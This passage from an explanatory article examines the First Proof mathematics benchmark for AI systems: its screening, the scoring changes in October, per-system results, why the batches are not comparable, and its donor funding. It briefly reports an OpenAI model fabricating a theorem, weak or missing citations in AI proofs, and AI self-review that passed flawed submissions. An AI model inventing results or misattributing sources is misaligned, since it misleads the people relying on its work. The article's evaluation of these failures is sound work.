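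The screening was supposed to remove problems that could be solved by adapting a closely related published proof. It missed Problem 2, even though the author had named the related proof in his statement. Presumably the organisers thought adapting the proof was hard enough to be worth testing, or relied on the April models having failed to do it. Without Problem 2, ProofCouncil would have had five passes, and the UCLA system and GPT-5.5 Pro would have had four each.

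A related published argument didn't guarantee success, however. Problem 10 adapts a 2024 argument about groups to von Neumann algebras, a kind of infinite-dimensional matrix system, as its authors pointed out in advance. ProofCouncil and GPT-5.5 Pro found a workable strategy but left out so much of the technical argument that the referees asked for major revisions. Williams told *Nature* she thought the unsolved problems weren't necessarily harder, just further from the existing literature. That explanation fits Problem 4 better than Problem 10.

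### An open round in the summer

The organisers kept February's open format for a smaller group of problems, which they set aside for a community experiment in June and July. Anyone could try any AI system on these problems, including the private systems that the main test excluded. The organisers planned to release two problems on 17 June, publish the solutions a week later, and then repeat this with several more.

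The organizers asked participants for a full transcript showing any human help and a record of the computing used, but they didn't plan to verify either. The experiment therefore had most of February's weaknesses, but these couldn't affect the official scores because it was separate from the benchmark. People could also practise on its problems without using up the ones in the benchmark.

### What changed in October

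The organisers tested five systems on the third batch between 2 and 5 October, again with 24 hours and no human input. Human proofs could now be up to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a proof like the ones for Problem 2 could get full marks for correctness and a low mark for attribution.

Scores could also be negative, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues report that the scale for correctness ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for no answer, and that 0.5 or more counted as correct. Suppose a system estimates that its proof has a 40% chance of scoring 1 and a 60% chance of scoring −1. Submitting it would score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the system should leave the problem blank.

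Anthropic's entry, Siege, was built on Claude Opus 5.5. It left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right, so on this small sample, leaving problems blank didn't make Siege's submitted answers more reliable. Most people will quote the number of correct answers, which counts a blank the same as a wrong proof, so the benefit of negative scoring shows only in the full scores.

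ProofCouncil, whose new version used several models, including Astra, came first with nine. MerLean, another academic harness based partly on Astra, got only four, fewer than Astra on its own, so adding more software doesn't always help. The fifth system, Humanize, used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All its submissions contained major errors, and it scored zero and cost about $2,000.

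Between them, the systems solved every problem. First Proof also reports that citations had improved, though not enough. Referees considered the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. In June, they had found missing or incorrect references in at least eight of GPT-5.5 Pro's answers.

The October announcement does not mention any question whose answer turned out to be online. Three of the systems, Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean, could search the web, so they would probably have found and used a published solution. The weak citations make it harder to tell how much the systems took from related papers.

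The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in the fourth batch, in the first half of January 2027, because problems hard enough for the leading models reveal little about a system that solves none of them.

### Why the three batches aren't one scale

The best scores over the eight months were two, six and nine. AI certainly improved in that time, but the organisers also changed the test, so the scores alone don't measure its progress.

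| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Anyone | Organisers | Organisers |
| When questions became public | Before solvers began | After grading | After grading |
| Graders | Volunteers online | 2–3 referees per answer | 2–3 referees per answer |
| Standard for a correct answer | No formal standard | Minor revisions or better | Correctness score of at least 0.5 |
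| Best score | 2 in the team's own trials | 6 | 9 |

DeepMind's Aletheia had already solved six problems in February, by its own team's count. Longer page limits also allowed harder questions, though a longer proof isn't always harder to find. Each batch came from different authors in different fields.

GPT-5.5 Pro scored five out of ten in June and GPT-6 Astra scored seven out of ten in October. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better. The difference in cost is more definite, at $36 for Astra and $117 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

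First Proof describes ProofCouncil's total of nine as two more than in the previous batch. Its total in the June decisions was six, so the increase is three. It would be two only if ProofCouncil were credited for Problem 6, for which it produced no answer.

Later runs on old questions are even harder to compare. In September, Jiang and colleagues tried a new UCLA harness called Ansatz on the June problems and recorded nine complete solutions. They turned off web access, but the human proofs had been public for three months, and they let the system continue on two problems after its time ran out. AI models also checked the proofs. In a related experiment, the parts of the system that wrote the proofs also reviewed them and rejected only three of 831 submissions. A fresh reviewer checked 206 of the accepted submissions and rejected 20. Ansatz may well be better than the June systems, but its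 score of nine isn't directly comparable with ProofCouncil's six.

The organisers could have made a direct comparison by also running GPT-5.5 Pro on the October questions. That would have cost about as much as the June run ($117), far less than bringing 30 mathematicians together. But the referees would have had ten more proofs to read, and their time is probably harder to find than the money.

### Who pays for the test

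In February, the team had no funding and no ties to AI companies. That changed because it needed money to rent machines, run expensive harnesses and hold meetings for referees. The organisers set up a non-profit, the First Proof Foundation, and asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems they were considering for the test. Anthropic and OpenAI both donated.

"Unrestricted" means the donor can't tie the money to a particular use. The foundation spends it on creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for the referees. It doesn't use the money to pay its directors or editorial board, and it publishes reports of its expenses. Other donors paid for testing the academic systems in June. By October, the foundation's supporters included DARPA (the US defence research agency) and Google.org (Google's charitable arm).

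These safeguards don't remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI helps pay for a test that its models take, and in October Anthropic did too. A foundation that needs donations every few months has a reason not to annoy its donors, even if nobody asks it for a favour. The organisers protect the test better by keeping referees from knowing whose answer they're reading, and by publishing the answers, reviews and logs for anyone to check.

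Tao calls First Proof "an independent assessment" of AI's abilities. He was a principal investigator on the UCLA system it tested in June, so he isn't a disinterested judge, but the published results support his description. The organisers published a score of three for Anthropic's system while Anthropic was a donor, and in June they reported that OpenAI's model had fabricated a theorem.
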